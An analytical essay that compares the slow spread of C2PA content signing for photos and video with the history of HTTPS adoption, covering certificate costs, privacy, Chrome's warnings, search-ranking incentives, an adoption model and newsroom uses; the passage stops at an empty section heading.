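In August 2025 Sony was offering signing only to news agencies. By December 2026 other owners of supported cameras could pay $24.99 a year for a licence that makes the camera sign still photos, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*. A separate service, Camera Verify, creates a web page that a photographer can link to as evidence of how a picture was made.

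| Item | Who pays | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the C2PA standard | Nobody | Free | C2PA |
| Seat on C2PA's steering committee, which approves the final standard | Companies that want a say in it | $27,000 | Kaye and Dixon |
| Level 1 certificate from SSL.com | Maker of an approved product | First one free, for a year | *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document* |
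| Signing licence for a Sony camera | Photographer | $24.99 a year | Sony |
| Sony's Camera Verify, 1 credit a month | Photographer | Free, but requires the licence | Sony |
| Sony's Camera Verify, 30 credits a month | Photographer | $7.99 a month, plus the licence | Sony |

A photographer with the licence and the 30-credit plan pays about $121 a year, which falls between GoDaddy's price for a web certificate in 2015 and the average for the big certificate authorities. Google builds signing into the Pixel 10 at no separate charge. It seems unlikely that many amateurs will pay Sony for a signature that few websites display, so signing will spread faster where the maker absorbs the cost, as hosting companies did with HTTPS.

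### Could a free, automatic issuer exist for media?

Let's Encrypt can issue a certificate to a stranger because it only has to verify that the applicant controls a domain, which a computer can test remotely. A C2PA signing certificate certifies how a product behaves. A camera should sign only what its sensor records, and an editing program should record the edits people made. An automated test can't verify this, because a dishonest program could answer every challenge correctly and then sign whatever its user liked, so the conformance programme has to examine the product's design.

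Once a product has passed review, much of the rest can be automated. C2PA notes that a device may have to present hardware-backed evidence when it asks for a certificate. For example, a phone's security chip can sign a statement about which software the phone is running. The CA's computers check the statement and issue the certificate, and the phone can ask again whenever it needs another. This is close to ACME, except that people first review each product once. A single review can then cover millions of phones, much as one hosting company's decision covered millions of sites.

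Small developers do worse under this arrangement. A hobbyist can get a Let's Encrypt certificate for a website as easily as a large company can, but a hobbyist who makes a camera app has to go through the same queue and write the same kind of security document as Google. Open-source developers also have trouble protecting their signing keys, because a key inside software that runs on a user's own computer is hard to hide from that user. They could keep the key on a server, but then they would have to pay for the server and users would have to send it their files. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* warns that niche tools may struggle to get onto the trust list and that the cost of signing tools may exclude marginalised people.

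Even a perfect review can't prevent deceptive photos, since a genuine camera will sign a photograph of a screen. To detect this, Sony records depth information, which shows whether the camera faced a three-dimensional subject or a flat picture. This check is useful and can be automated, but it doesn't catch a staged scene or a false caption. Sony says that Camera Verify does not verify whether claims about what a photo shows are true.

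A free issuer looks more practical for publishers, because a certificate could identify a web domain instead of a product. An ACME-style CA could check that an applicant controls a newspaper's domain, as Let's Encrypt does, and a signature on a picture would then mean that whoever controls the domain had signed it. That would be useful to readers who know the newspaper, though they would learn nothing about the camera.

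Fraudsters could use such an issuer too. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, used HTTPS by 2019. Aas and colleagues argue that CAs can't police what sites contain, and Let's Encrypt stopped checking applicants against Google's list of dangerous sites. A CA for publishers' pictures could defend the same position, but only if the software displaying the signature showed the domain name plainly and didn't present the signature as a general mark of authenticity.

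Conditions for free certificates are also less favourable in media signing than they were on the web. Aas and colleagues compare Let's Encrypt with DANE, an earlier system that let sites publish their keys in DNS records without paying a CA. DANE came out in 2012 and was barely adopted. Major browsers didn't support it, so sites had no reason to use it, and because few sites used it, browser makers had no reason to add support. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem by issuing ordinary certificates that browsers already checked. Most software that displays pictures doesn't check for signatures, so in this respect media signing is closer to DANE.

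### The cost to the signer's privacy

A site owner who gets a web certificate reveals a domain name, which was public anyway. Let's Encrypt asks for a public key and, optionally, an email address. A signed photograph can reveal where and when someone took it and with what model of phone, which may matter far more than any fee to a person filming police violence.

Removing the photographer's name from the record doesn't fully solve this. If a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, anyone who can tie one picture to its owner can tie all the others to the same person. Google's Pixel 10 avoids this by using a new certificate for each photo. The CA could still connect the certificates to a phone if it kept the necessary records, so the photographer has to trust the CA's practices. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes options from pseudonyms to full anonymity for people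 who want to authenticate a picture but fear retribution.

Kaye and Dixon, writing for the World Privacy Forum, a US research group, are concerned about the other data in the manifest and about pressure on people to identify themselves. C2PA lets a signer remove location data, but the new manifest shows that something was removed and usually what kind of data it was. Records of editing actions can't be removed. If a watermark or fingerprint links the picture to an online store of manifests, somebody may be able to recover an earlier manifest with the sensitive details intact. Kaye and Dixon also cite Ingo Boltz, who tested signed photographs on an election observation mission and warned of "the threat of persecution through metadata" that identifies a phone and its owner. WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people document abuses on video, took part in C2PA's study of potential harms,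 and Kaye and Dixon list it among the organisations worried about marginalised and vulnerable creators.

C2PA concedes much of this. In its harms documentation, it accepts that using its tools in hostile political conditions "may result in human rights violations", and it describes how a government could issue signing certificates to all its citizens and then require journalists to use them. The passages that Kaye and Dixon quote come from the documentation for version 1.4, before C2PA took personal identity out of the core standard. That change removed one danger from the standard, but the separate identity assertion can accept government documents, so a state could still demand that people attach an identity assertion to their media.

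C2PA says that its core standard does not attribute media to people, and that adding personal information should be a choice. Its *Due Diligence Actions* advise software makers to make assertions containing personal information opt-in, and to warn creators that this information could be recovered from online stores. They also propose that C2PA lobby for laws that prevent misuse. These measures are sensible, but C2PA can't enforce most of them against a government or a company that ignores the advice. It has some power over companies that want trusted certificates, and could make clear consent a condition of passing the conformance programme.

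Requiring opt-in also makes it harder for signing to become the default. HTTPS could spread without anyone's consent because encrypting a connection almost never harms the site owner. If a phone signs every photo automatically, its owner's protection depends on how well the maker designed it, but if owners have to opt in, far fewer photos will probably be signed. One compromise is for the phone to sign automatically with a certificate that can't be linked to its other photos, and to leave out location and identity unless the owner adds them. The manifest would then show that the photo came from a camera while disclosing little about the person who took it.

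Someone who sends a picture to a newspaper has another form of protection, because the newsroom can remove the original record, as IPTC advises, and publish under its own signature. Someone who posts directly to a social network lacks this protection and, if viewers come to doubt unsigned pictures, will have to choose between attaching a record that might identify them and posting a picture that people are less likely to believe.

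## Browser warnings against HTTP, and whether anyone could warn against unsigned media

Viewers will doubt unsigned pictures sooner if their software warns them. Browsers eventually began warning about plain HTTP, but for about twenty years they marked HTTPS pages with a padlock and left HTTP pages unmarked. On 12 December 2014, Chris Palmer of Google's Chrome security team emailed other developers a proposal to change that. It is still online as *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The team argued that people don't generally notice a missing warning. Yet HTTP, which has no protection, was the only kind of connection that browsers never warned about.

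Chrome took nearly twelve years to begin asking every user for permission before opening an HTTP page. Google made the change in small steps and timed each one so that few users would run into it.

### Features for secure pages only

Browser makers began by withholding new features from insecure pages. Chromium's *Prefer Secure Origins For Powerful New Features* proposed that powerful new features should work only on secure pages, and gave service workers as the example. Service workers are scripts that a site installs in the browser to handle its requests, so an attacker who planted one over an unencrypted connection could keep controlling what the user saw of the site. The rule broke no existing sites, because none could yet depend on a new feature.

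Taking away features that HTTP pages already used was harder. In February 2015 Joel Weinberger of Google announced that Chrome would remove a handful of them from HTTP pages, including access to the user's location, camera and microphone. HTTPS then carried 33.7% of Firefox page loads, according to Cloudflare's early 2018 post *HTTPS or bust*. In April 2015 Mozilla announced that it would phase out HTTP, first by setting a date after which new features would be available only to secure sites.

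Weinberger's *Intent to Remove* (2015) used Chrome's usage counts to argue for blocking location access on HTTP pages. About 0.47% of page loads used location from secure pages and 0.033% from HTTP pages, so only around 6% of uses were insecure, and that share was falling. Chrome had already blocked camera and microphone access on HTTP pages when about 4% of uses were insecure. Google blocked location on HTTP pages with Chrome 50, on 20 April 2016. More than half of all page loads still used HTTP at the time, but most pages that requested location already used HTTPS, so Google could restrict location years before it could restrict HTTP pages in general.

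Firefox was in a worse position to follow Chrome. A comment on Mozilla's bug tracker noted that a much larger proportion of location requests came from HTTP pages in Firefox than in Chrome. By January 2018, though, nearly 70% of Firefox page loads used HTTPS, and Mozilla's *Secure Contexts Everywhere* restricted all new web features to secure pages, effective immediately.

### "Not secure"

A warning bothers a site's visitors as well as its owner, whereas a missing feature bothers mainly the owner. *Moving Towards a More Secure Web* (Schechter, 2016) cited studies showing that people stop noticing warnings they see too often. Google therefore planned to add warnings gradually, and began with HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers.

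The table lists Chrome's main steps with the HTTPS share at about the time of each. The first two shares are Firefox figures from Cloudflare, and the third is a worldwide figure from Duo, a security company. The last two are Chrome figures for public sites that Thompson and colleagues gave in October 2025. These sources measure HTTPS use differently, so the shares are only roughly comparable.

| Date | Chrome version | New warning | HTTPS share of page loads |
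|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 56 | "Not secure" on HTTP pages with password or card fields | 52% |
| October 2017 | 62 | The same label when a user types anything into an HTTP page, and on every HTTP page in private browsing | About 63% |
| July 2018 | 68 | The same label on all HTTP pages | 73% |
| April 2026 | 147 | A request for permission before opening a public HTTP site, for users of a stricter protection mode | 97 to 99% |
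| September 2026 | 154 | The same request, for all users | 97 to 99% |

Palmer's team had suggested thresholds of this kind in 2014, as a starting point for discussion. Browsers would put a mild mark on HTTP pages once 65% of use was secure and a clear warning at 75%, and would stop marking HTTPS pages at 85%. Google followed this plan fairly closely. Schechter (2018), in *Evolving Chrome's security indicators*, explained that HTTP use had previously been too high to put a strong red warning on every HTTP page. In September 2018 Chrome dropped the word "Secure" from HTTPS pages so that users would come to expect pages to be safe by default, and in October it began turning the HTTP label red whenever a user typed something.

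By then most page loads used HTTPS, but a great many sites still used HTTP. Duo reported in July 2018 that more than half of the million most popular sites would get the new label, according to a count by the researchers Troy Hunt and Scott Helme. The gap between page loads and sites worked in Google's favour here. An ordinary user saw the label on perhaps a quarter of pages, while hundreds of thousands of owners of smaller sites saw it on their own home page. Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* describes motivating those owners as one of the label's purposes.

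It is hard to say how much of the growth in HTTPS the warnings caused. In Cloudflare's list, Firefox's HTTPS share rose by about 7 percentage points a year between Palmer's email and Schechter's September 2016 announcement, and by more than 18 points a year from then until January 2018. But Let's Encrypt was growing then too, and adoption often speeds up partway through anyway.

Schechter (2017) reported in *Next Steps Toward More Connection Security* that the fraction of desktop visits going to HTTP pages with password or card forms had fallen by 23% since Chrome's first warning, less than three months earlier. Over the same weeks, HTTP's share of all Firefox page loads fell from 48.1% to 43.7%, a relative drop of only 9%. The two browsers count differently, and Mozilla had announced its own warnings for password fields, but the gap still suggests that site owners responded to the label.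 Some may only have moved the login form to a secure page.

### Chrome asks before it connects

DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, call the "Not secure" label the strongest warning a browser could give while HTTP was common without ruining the user's experience. Its main weakness is that it appears only after the browser has loaded the page, when anyone intercepting the connection may already have read or altered it. Chrome also never shows the label for an HTTP address that immediately redirects to an HTTPS one, although an attacker can hijack that first request.

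Google's remedy was a setting called "Always Use Secure Connections", which it had offered as an option since 2022. With the setting on, Chrome tries every address over HTTPS first, even when the link specifies HTTP. If that fails, it asks the user's permission before loading the page over HTTP. Many sites support HTTPS but don't redirect visitors to it, so the setting encrypts their traffic without any work by the owner.

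Thompson and colleagues announced that the warning would become the default in version 147 in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen Enhanced Safe Browsing, and in version 154 in October for everyone else. Google kept to this timetable, with version 154 slightly early. The Japanese software news site 窓の杜 (2026), in *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に*, reported that Google released it for desktop computers on 22 September with the warning on by default. On 21 October DeBlasio and colleagues confirmed that the protection covered all users.

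Thompson and colleagues thought that a warning on every HTTP visit would be too disruptive, even when 98% of visits use HTTPS. Chrome therefore asks once per site, and asks again only if the user has stayed away from the site for two weeks. It skips router settings pages and company intranets. Oberoi (2026), in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*, notes that users can still continue to the page or turn the setting off.

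Nearly 95% of desktop users see no Chrome warning about insecure sites in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more, according to early Google figures reported in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026). Before the change, Google had approached the companies responsible for the most HTTP visits. Thompson and colleagues say that for many of them, moving to HTTPS wasn't especially hard but hadn't received attention.

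### One company could set the date

In early 2018 Chrome accounted for 56.6% of the desktop requests that reached Cloudflare's servers, and Microsoft's and Apple's browsers for almost 20% between them. Once Chrome labelled HTTP pages, more than half of a typical site's desktop visitors would see the label. Google did not need to wait for Microsoft and Apple, which Cloudflare expected to lag behind Google and Mozilla.

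The 2026 warning followed the same pattern. Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025) reported that other browsers already offered similar modes as an option, and that Chrome's size might influence browsers that share its code. Google says Chrome is the first to turn the warning on for all users and hopes other browsers will follow.

On 3 December 2026, Google announced its latest deadline in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). The company gave websites a little over three months, until 15 March 2027, to replace any certificate that depends on an ECDSA P-256 certificate authority key. From that day, Chrome will show a full-page warning on sites that haven't switched. The change is part of a move to encryption that quantum computers can't break.

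Market share was only part of what made the warnings possible. Google was labelling other people's sites, so it lost little when a visitor turned back. Cloudflare, which itself makes money from web security, argued that Google stood to gain, because people who feel safe online spend more time with the ads Google sells. Site owners could also get the label removed, and by 2018 the owner of a small site could usually do so with a free certificate.

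### What Google's media checks do

Google also makes much of the software people use to view pictures, and in May 2026 it announced checks for several of its products. 9to5Google's *Google is adding AI detection for photos, videos, and audio to Search* reported that people could now ask whether an image came from AI in three parts of Search: Lens, which searches by picture; Circle to Search, which looks up whatever a user circles on a phone screen; and AI Mode, which works like a chatbot. Chrome would get the same tools in the following weeks.

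Google's AI content checks can use Content Credentials or SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google puts into AI-made media. According to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026), the SynthID check already worked in the Gemini app, Google's AI assistant, and was moving into Search. The Content Credentials check was only starting to appear in the Gemini app and would come to Search and Chrome "later". In Chrome, the planned check is part of the browser's version of Gemini, so the user has to open the assistant and ask about a particular picture. It is unclear whether the Content Credentials check has since reached Chrome.

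Google's texting app, Messages, had a credentials check by early September. Users find it by pressing and holding a picture, tapping "Info" and scrolling down to "How this was made" (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). That entry may show that the file came from a camera, or that somebody edited it with AI or other tools. When the record is ambiguous, the app shows a notice that the picture "may have been edited by AI tools". When there is no compatible manifest, the entry doesn't appear. The check works only in the Android app, not in the web version.

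Like the padlock in 2014, these show something when the protection is present and nothing when it's absent, so none of them warns about unsigned media. Unlike them, the padlock appeared without anyone asking for it. Google said in May that people had used its SynthID checks 50 million times and that it had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos. That is about one check for every 2,000 watermarked files, while Chrome checks a certificate on every HTTPS connection.

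Instagram comes closest to displaying provenance automatically. Google said that Meta, which owns Instagram, would recognise photos and videos shot on Pixel phones and label them as camera-made. The label would apply only to signed files, so unsigned photos would look the same as before.

### What a warning on unsigned pictures would do

Suppose a browser or social network put a warning on every picture without a manifest. In an example with invented shares, 1,000 pictures are split evenly between real photographs and AI-made pictures, and 0.2% of the real photographs and 60% of the AI-made pictures carry a manifest when they reach the viewer.

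Only one of the 500 real photographs has a manifest, so the warning appears on the other 499. Of the 500 AI-made pictures, it appears on the 200 without a manifest and misses the 300 with one. Real photographs therefore account for 499 of the 699 warnings, or 71%.

Write r for the share of real photographs that arrive signed and a for the share of AI-made pictures that do. With equal numbers of each,

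share of warnings on real photographs = (1 − r) / ((1 − r) + (1 − a))

The next table keeps a at 60% and raises r.

| Real photographs that arrive signed | Warnings on real photographs | Warnings on AI-made pictures | Share of warnings on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 499 | 200 | 71% |
| 20% | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| 50% | 250 | 200 | 56% |
| 80% | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 95% | 25 | 200 | 11% |
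| 99% | 5 | 200 | 2% |

Raising the share of signed photographs from almost none to half would take an enormous effort by phone makers and social networks, and most of the warnings would still be on real photographs. The share of mistaken warnings would drop quickly only as signing became nearly universal. For much the same reason, Google waited until HTTPS was common before it labelled every HTTP page.

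The share of warnings that are wrong also depends on how many of the pictures are real. If 900 of the 1,000 are real and 95% of those are signed, 45 warnings fall on real photographs and 40 on AI-made ones. For only 10% of warnings to be wrong in that mixture, about 99.5% of real photographs would have to arrive signed.

More signing by AI companies makes the warning less useful, because a larger share of the warnings falls on real photographs. If 90% of the AI-made pictures were signed instead of 60%, while only 0.2% of real photographs were signed, as before, then 499 of 549 warnings, or 91%, would be on real photographs. AI tools are currently the main source of signed images on news sites, so signing is spreading in the order that helps this kind of warning least.

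Software can do better with the same 1,000 pictures by ignoring the unsigned ones and labelling those whose manifest lists an AI tool. That rule labels 300 AI-made pictures and no real photographs. But it catches only AI images whose makers left the manifest in place, either because they didn't mind being caught or because they didn't think about it.

Chrome's practice of asking once per site is also hard to copy, because nearly every picture a person sees is new. In the first example, someone who looks at 1,000 pictures in a week would see 699 warnings. A social network could ask once per account instead, but an account that posts honest photographs one day can post a fake the next. Labels also have the timing problem that DeBlasio and colleagues describe for web pages, because the viewer has usually seen the picture before noticing anything beside it.

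### Who could give the warning

As long as iPhones don't sign their photos, a company that warned about unsigned photos would be warning about practically every picture taken with an iPhone. The phone's owner couldn't remove the warning the way a website owner could in 2018 by switching to HTTPS. An add-on app might sign new pictures, but most people will use the camera app that came with the phone.

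Google could do this in Chrome, but many people see most of their pictures in social network apps, which Chrome doesn't control. Each network would have to warn about its own users' posts, whereas Chrome's warnings are about other people's websites. The network may also have removed the manifest itself. Goedecke gives the example of a signed image sent as a Facebook message, which has lost its manifest by the time the recipient downloads it. A warning on that image would make the sender seem responsible for a loss that Facebook caused.

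Many more companies would have to agree than for HTTPS. Apple and Samsung would have to sign ordinary photographs, the makers of editing software would have to preserve the provenance record, and the big networks would have to keep and display it. Google controls a phone, a browser, a search engine and a messaging app, more than any other company, but it still can't warn against unsigned media the way Chrome 68 warned against HTTP. Without a count of views of signed media, nobody could tell when a threshold like Palmer's had been reached.

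A narrower warning might be possible much sooner if somebody finds a small group of pictures in which signing is already normal, the equivalent of location requests in 2015. Insurance is one candidate. Tarre mentions fraud prevention among the uses for a detection service that Google is selling to businesses. An insurer could go further and require customers to photograph damage with its own app, which would sign every picture. A missing manifest would then be a good reason to ask questions, because an honest customer would rarely send a picture without one. This would not help with a stranger's photo of a street protest, just as Chrome's early restrictions did not affect most web pages.

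### Whether signing a few files is worth anything

Goedecke thinks Content Credentials won't be useful until every camera maker signs by default and every social network keeps the manifest. Until then, he argues, companies will adopt them mainly because they make good "safety theater". The arithmetic above supports him for spotting fakes.

Signing can also defend a real picture. A photographer accused of generating a picture because it looks too good can answer with a record from the camera, even if no other photographer has one. 9to5Google mentions this as a benefit of the Instagram label for Pixel photos. Goedecke makes a similar point in a passage about whistleblowers, saying that attribution "heads off" the reply that AI made the picture. He is right that partial signing doesn't expose fakes, but he goes too far in calling it useless.

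Signing still benefits early adopters less than HTTPS did. The first bank to encrypt its site protected every customer on every visit, including those who had never heard of encryption. A signature protects a photographer only if the record survives and someone who doubts the picture checks it. With Google's current tools, the photographer may have to tell that person where to tap.

Low adoption also makes forgery matter more. In the first example, only one real photograph carries a camera's manifest, so if one of the 500 AI-made pictures carried a forged one, half of the camera records in the set would be false. If 400 real photographs were signed, the same forgery would be one record in 401. Honest signers therefore benefit from other people's signatures after all, because any given record is then more likely to be genuine. Goedecke describes ways to trick a camera into signing a picture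 fed to it, but expects that most people won't be able to do this. Forgers also have little reason to try while hardly anyone looks at the records, but they will have more reason if people come to rely on them.

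## Search ranking and other rewards for adopting

In August 2014, more than two years before Chrome first labeled HTTP pages "Not secure", Google began rewarding HTTPS pages with a slightly higher ranking in its search results. The announcement, *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014), described the signal as "very lightweight". It affected fewer than 1% of searches worldwide and counted for less than the quality of a page's content. Google said it might strengthen the signal once site owners had time to switch.

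Gary Illyes, the Google employee who wrote the signal, said it read only the first five characters of a page's address. Search Engine Land's *Google's HTTPS algorithm still only looks at the URL* reported that a page got the boost even if its certificate was invalid. Illyes called the boost a possible tiebreaker between two otherwise equal results and told site owners it was "perfectly fine" not to switch, according to Search Engine Land's *Google's Gary Illyes* (2015). Search Engine Roundtable reported in April 2017 that Google had considered a stronger signal but "decided against it".

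### What the ranking signal changed

Google applied its HTTPS ranking signal to every site at once, so there was no comparison group for measuring its effect. The remaining evidence is what site owners told the trade press and how many sites switched to HTTPS.

Search Engine Roundtable (2015) reported that many site owners had not found the HTTPS ranking signal significant. A year later, Search Engine Journal's *30% of Search Results are Now HTTPS, According to Moz Study* reported that some owners had moved quickly, while others thought the reward too small for the effort or feared the risks. Switching changes the address of every page on a site, and a badly handled switch can reduce search traffic.

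Moz, which makes search marketing tools, found that 32.5% of the first-page Google results it tracked in late June 2016 used HTTPS (Search Engine Watch, 2016). By the following April, estimates had reached about half. But Southern, a writer for Search Engine Journal, noted that half of the top 20 domains in Moz's data still used HTTP, including eBay, Best Buy and Home Depot. Such companies compete hard for search traffic and could easily afford certificates. Moving a large site was expensive for other reasons, but a strong ranking reward would have covered that expense too.

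The share of first-page results on HTTPS can also rise even if no site owner responds to the ranking reward. Wikipedia, which appears on the first page for many searches, moved all its readers to HTTPS in June 2015, and that alone would have raised Moz's figure.

Illyes gave some figures at a marketing conference soon after the launch, but two reports of the talk disagree about one of them. Search Engine Land reported that about 10% of the addresses Google knew used HTTPS, compared with 30% of first-page results. A live account by the marketing firm Bruce Clay gives the 30% as the share of searches with at least one HTTPS result. If each of ten results had an independent 10% chance of using HTTPS, 65% of searches would show at least one, so in that case 30% would not be a sign that HTTPS pages were ranking well.

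The timing of sites' moves to HTTPS gives slightly better evidence. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018) used browsing records from 2013 to 2016 and found that only around 13% of domains used HTTPS, even partly, in June 2016. Migration sped up in the last months of the records, when several less popular sites switched. This was well over a year after the ranking signal began but only a few months after Let's Encrypt opened, which suggests that free certificates mattered more than ranking, though the number of sites is small.

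Other changes that favoured HTTPS followed the ranking signal too closely for timing to show whether the signal itself increased adoption. *Timeline of HTTPS adoption* puts Cloudflare's free encryption less than two months after the signal, the announcement of Let's Encrypt a little over three months after it, and Chrome's plan for warnings about four months after it. Google also planned to serve the vast majority of its display advertisements over HTTPS by the end of June 2015, which removed one of publishers' main reasons for waiting.

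Some site owners may even have switched to HTTPS for a reward that never came. According to one Search Engine Journal article, Google's incentive had perhaps fallen short and the company was turning to browser warnings, but a stronger ranking signal was still likely. I think it would be wrong to dismiss the signal entirely on this evidence.

Google's ranking boost for HTTPS probably persuaded few site owners by itself, but it gave marketing staff, who follow Google's announcements closely, a reason to raise HTTPS with their engineers.

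### Faster pages

Site owners often objected that encryption would slow their sites down, but browser makers soon limited a faster protocol to encrypted sites. Older versions of HTTP fetch a page's files a few at a time, whereas HTTP/2 sends many at once over a single connection. The standard allows HTTP/2 without encryption, but when Chrome began supporting it in February 2015, it did so only over HTTPS. An owner who wanted the faster protocol for Chrome users therefore had to encrypt.

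Switching to HTTPS also helped site owners see where their visitors came from. By default, a browser doesn't tell an HTTP site which page a visitor came from if that page used HTTPS, so owners of HTTP sites risked losing this information as Google and Facebook moved to HTTPS. *You, the Web and Your Device* found that many HTTPS sites passed the information on anyway, which weakened this incentive to switch.

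### When adopting pays

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, modelled why useful security technology often fails to spread. In their model, user i adopts when the benefit b_i(A) exceeds a fixed cost c_i, where A is the set of people who have adopted. The benefit grows as others adopt, so it may be smaller than the cost for the first users. If it is, nobody adopts, even if everyone would gain by adopting together.

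They gave HTTPS as an example of a partial escape. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use it, but that rule gave other sites no reason to encrypt. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates, while .com alone had 40 million registered names.

A simpler rule for a single owner splits the benefit into parts. Adopt if

b + v·s + r + p > c

The private benefit, b, is what the owner gains regardless of what anyone else does. The value of being checked, v, is what the owner would gain if every viewer's software verified the signature, and s is the share of viewers whose software does. The reward for adopting is r, the penalty avoided is p, and the cost is c. The table applies the rule to a small business's website and to a freelance news photographer with a Sony camera, using invented amounts in dollars a year.

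| | Small site, 2014 | Same site, 2018 | News photographer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private benefit (b) | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Value of being checked (v) | 30 | 30 | 600 |
| Share of viewers whose software checks (s) | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| v·s | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Reward (r) | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Penalty avoided (p) | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Total benefit | 60 | 130 | 51 |
| Cost (c) | 280 | 20 | 115 |
| Adopts? | No | Yes | No |

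In 2014 the site's owner would pay $180 for a certificate and spend $100 worth of time installing it, to gain $60. By 2018 the host supplies the certificate free, and the owner spends only $20 worth of time on checks. The reward is larger because HTTP/2 makes the site faster, and without HTTPS the site would lose business because of Chrome's warning.

For this owner the free certificate is enough, since b and v·s already exceed $20. An owner with a large archive of old pages might face a cost of $120. The private benefit and the value of being checked come to $50. Adding the reward brings the total to $70, adding only the warning's penalty brings it to $110, and adding both brings it to $130, which is enough. This owner would have stayed on HTTP if either the reward or the warning had been missing, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. Much of the difficulty in measuring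 the ranking signal's effect comes from cases like this, and better data would not remove it.

The share s makes HTTPS look better than it was. Every browser checked certificates, but only when the address began with "https". Ozment and Schechter pointed out that users had to notice when a site that should have been secure wasn't, and that most couldn't. Encryption still protected those users from eavesdroppers whenever it was on.

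The photographer's pictures would be worth far more if everyone's software checked them, but hardly anyone's does. At the prices in the table, signing becomes profitable once s passes about 12%. The photographer can't raise s, which depends on the companies that make browsers and social networks. The cost of signing and r could change sooner. If the camera signed automatically at no charge, as the Pixel 10 does, the cost would fall almost to zero and signing would be profitable immediately. An agency that bought only signed pictures would have the same effect through r, much as Visa's rule did for shops.

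### Who gains from signing now

Ozment and Schechter also describe technologies that start inside one organisation, where every member can benefit without waiting for outsiders to adopt them. Companies first bought fax machines to connect their own offices. News organisations are in a similar position, because a picture desk can check the signatures on incoming pictures even if no reader does.

A trial in Japan suggests that signing media could save fact-checkers a good deal of work. NTTドコモビジネス's *情報の真正性を可視化するC2PA技術を活用した偽・誤情報対策の開発・実証* (2026) describes a government-funded project in which a telecoms company built tools for signing media and checking the results, then tried them with organisations that do fact-checking. The tools cut fact-checking work by 73.8% in an election scenario and 31.1% in a disaster scenario, against a target of 15%. These are the developer's own figures for prepared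 scenarios, and a newsroom that receives mostly unsigned pictures would save much less.

小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, reports that more of the photographs arriving at broadcasters carry C2PA data, and that Sony released the first camcorder to support C2PA in 2025. Specialised news editing programs still lack support, though Adobe Premiere has it. 小寺 recommends that broadcasters require C2PA support when they buy equipment. Unlike most viewers, broadcasters would then be giving suppliers a direct commercial reason to add it.

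Outlets that face impersonation have another reason to adopt signing. Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #91 Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2pa Technology* reports that people imitated the brand of The Chanzo, a Tanzanian news site, and recirculated old videos during crises. Suspilne Ukraine, the wartime public broadcaster, wants audiences to be able to tell its journalism from synthetic pictures. It shows a "cr" mark on photographs on its own website, where it controls the display and can offer the provenance check to every visitor.

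Suspilne also paid for little of this itself. A grant from BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, covered two cameras and subscriptions to digital services, and SSL.com provided the certificates free. The project shows that a newsroom will sign when the benefit is high and somebody else pays, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary newsrooms, which face less serious threats and would have to pay more. At an industry meeting in Toronto in April 2026, Angela Pacienza, executive editor of *The Globe and Mail*, urged publishers to take the lead. IPTC quotes the view that "Big tech is not going to help us".

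The British government also wants to be recognisable. On 6 October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a trial lasting a few weeks to let the public, journalists and fact-checkers confirm that material came from an official source. They have to put the file through a separate checker, such as Adobe's Inspect tool. Journalists may well do that when a suspicious ministerial video appears, but few other people will.

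The trial covers only some of the government's material, which limits its use against forgeries. In Ozment and Schechter's example, Bob receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. He can safely reject it only if he knows that Alice signs everything she sends. Otherwise, Alice may have sent it without signing it. They propose that senders who always sign say so in a public, verifiable statement. A government department could make such a statement about its videos if it signed them all and the signatures survived reposting.

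Camera makers and AI companies have different reasons to adopt signing. Sony earns money from its signing licence and has shown a workflow with Reuters that carries live footage to editors, so signing helps it sell to newsrooms. An AI company can change its image generator once to sign every picture, at almost no cost per picture, and then point to a safeguard when critics blame it for deepfakes. The generator's users often gain nothing from the signature and may prefer to remove it.

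Platforms gain an easy way to recognise AI images, but many don't yet use it fully. IPTC discusses a March 2026 study in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had marked the images with an unsigned IPTC label, which the other platforms evidently weren't reading.

### Labels for camera-made media

The most visible reward for signing real media is a label. In October 2024 YouTube introduced "Captured with a camera" for videos whose record shows that they came from a camera and nobody altered their sound or pictures. To get the label, creators must use cameras, software or apps that attach C2PA data.

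PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* explains that a video qualifies for YouTube's label only if every tool used to make it supports version 2.1 or later of the standard. A video is disqualified if an edit breaks its provenance record or if it is saved somewhere that doesn't support the standard. The label appears in a section called "How this content was made", which viewers see only if they expand the video's description, so creators must take a lot of care to get a label that few people will read.

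According to Google, Google Photos labels ordinary Pixel 10 pictures "Media captured with a camera" and names the company that signed the information. Instagram uses the same wording as YouTube, and AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026) reports that Instagram's label allows minor edits. This is more practical for photographers, who nearly always crop or brighten their work.

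*Does Big Tech actually care about fighting AI slop* reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, thinks platforms need a way to label real media and expects camera makers to sign pictures when people take them. If they did, a camera label would be much easier to get, and a missing one would begin to be a reason to doubt a picture.

### Reach on social networks

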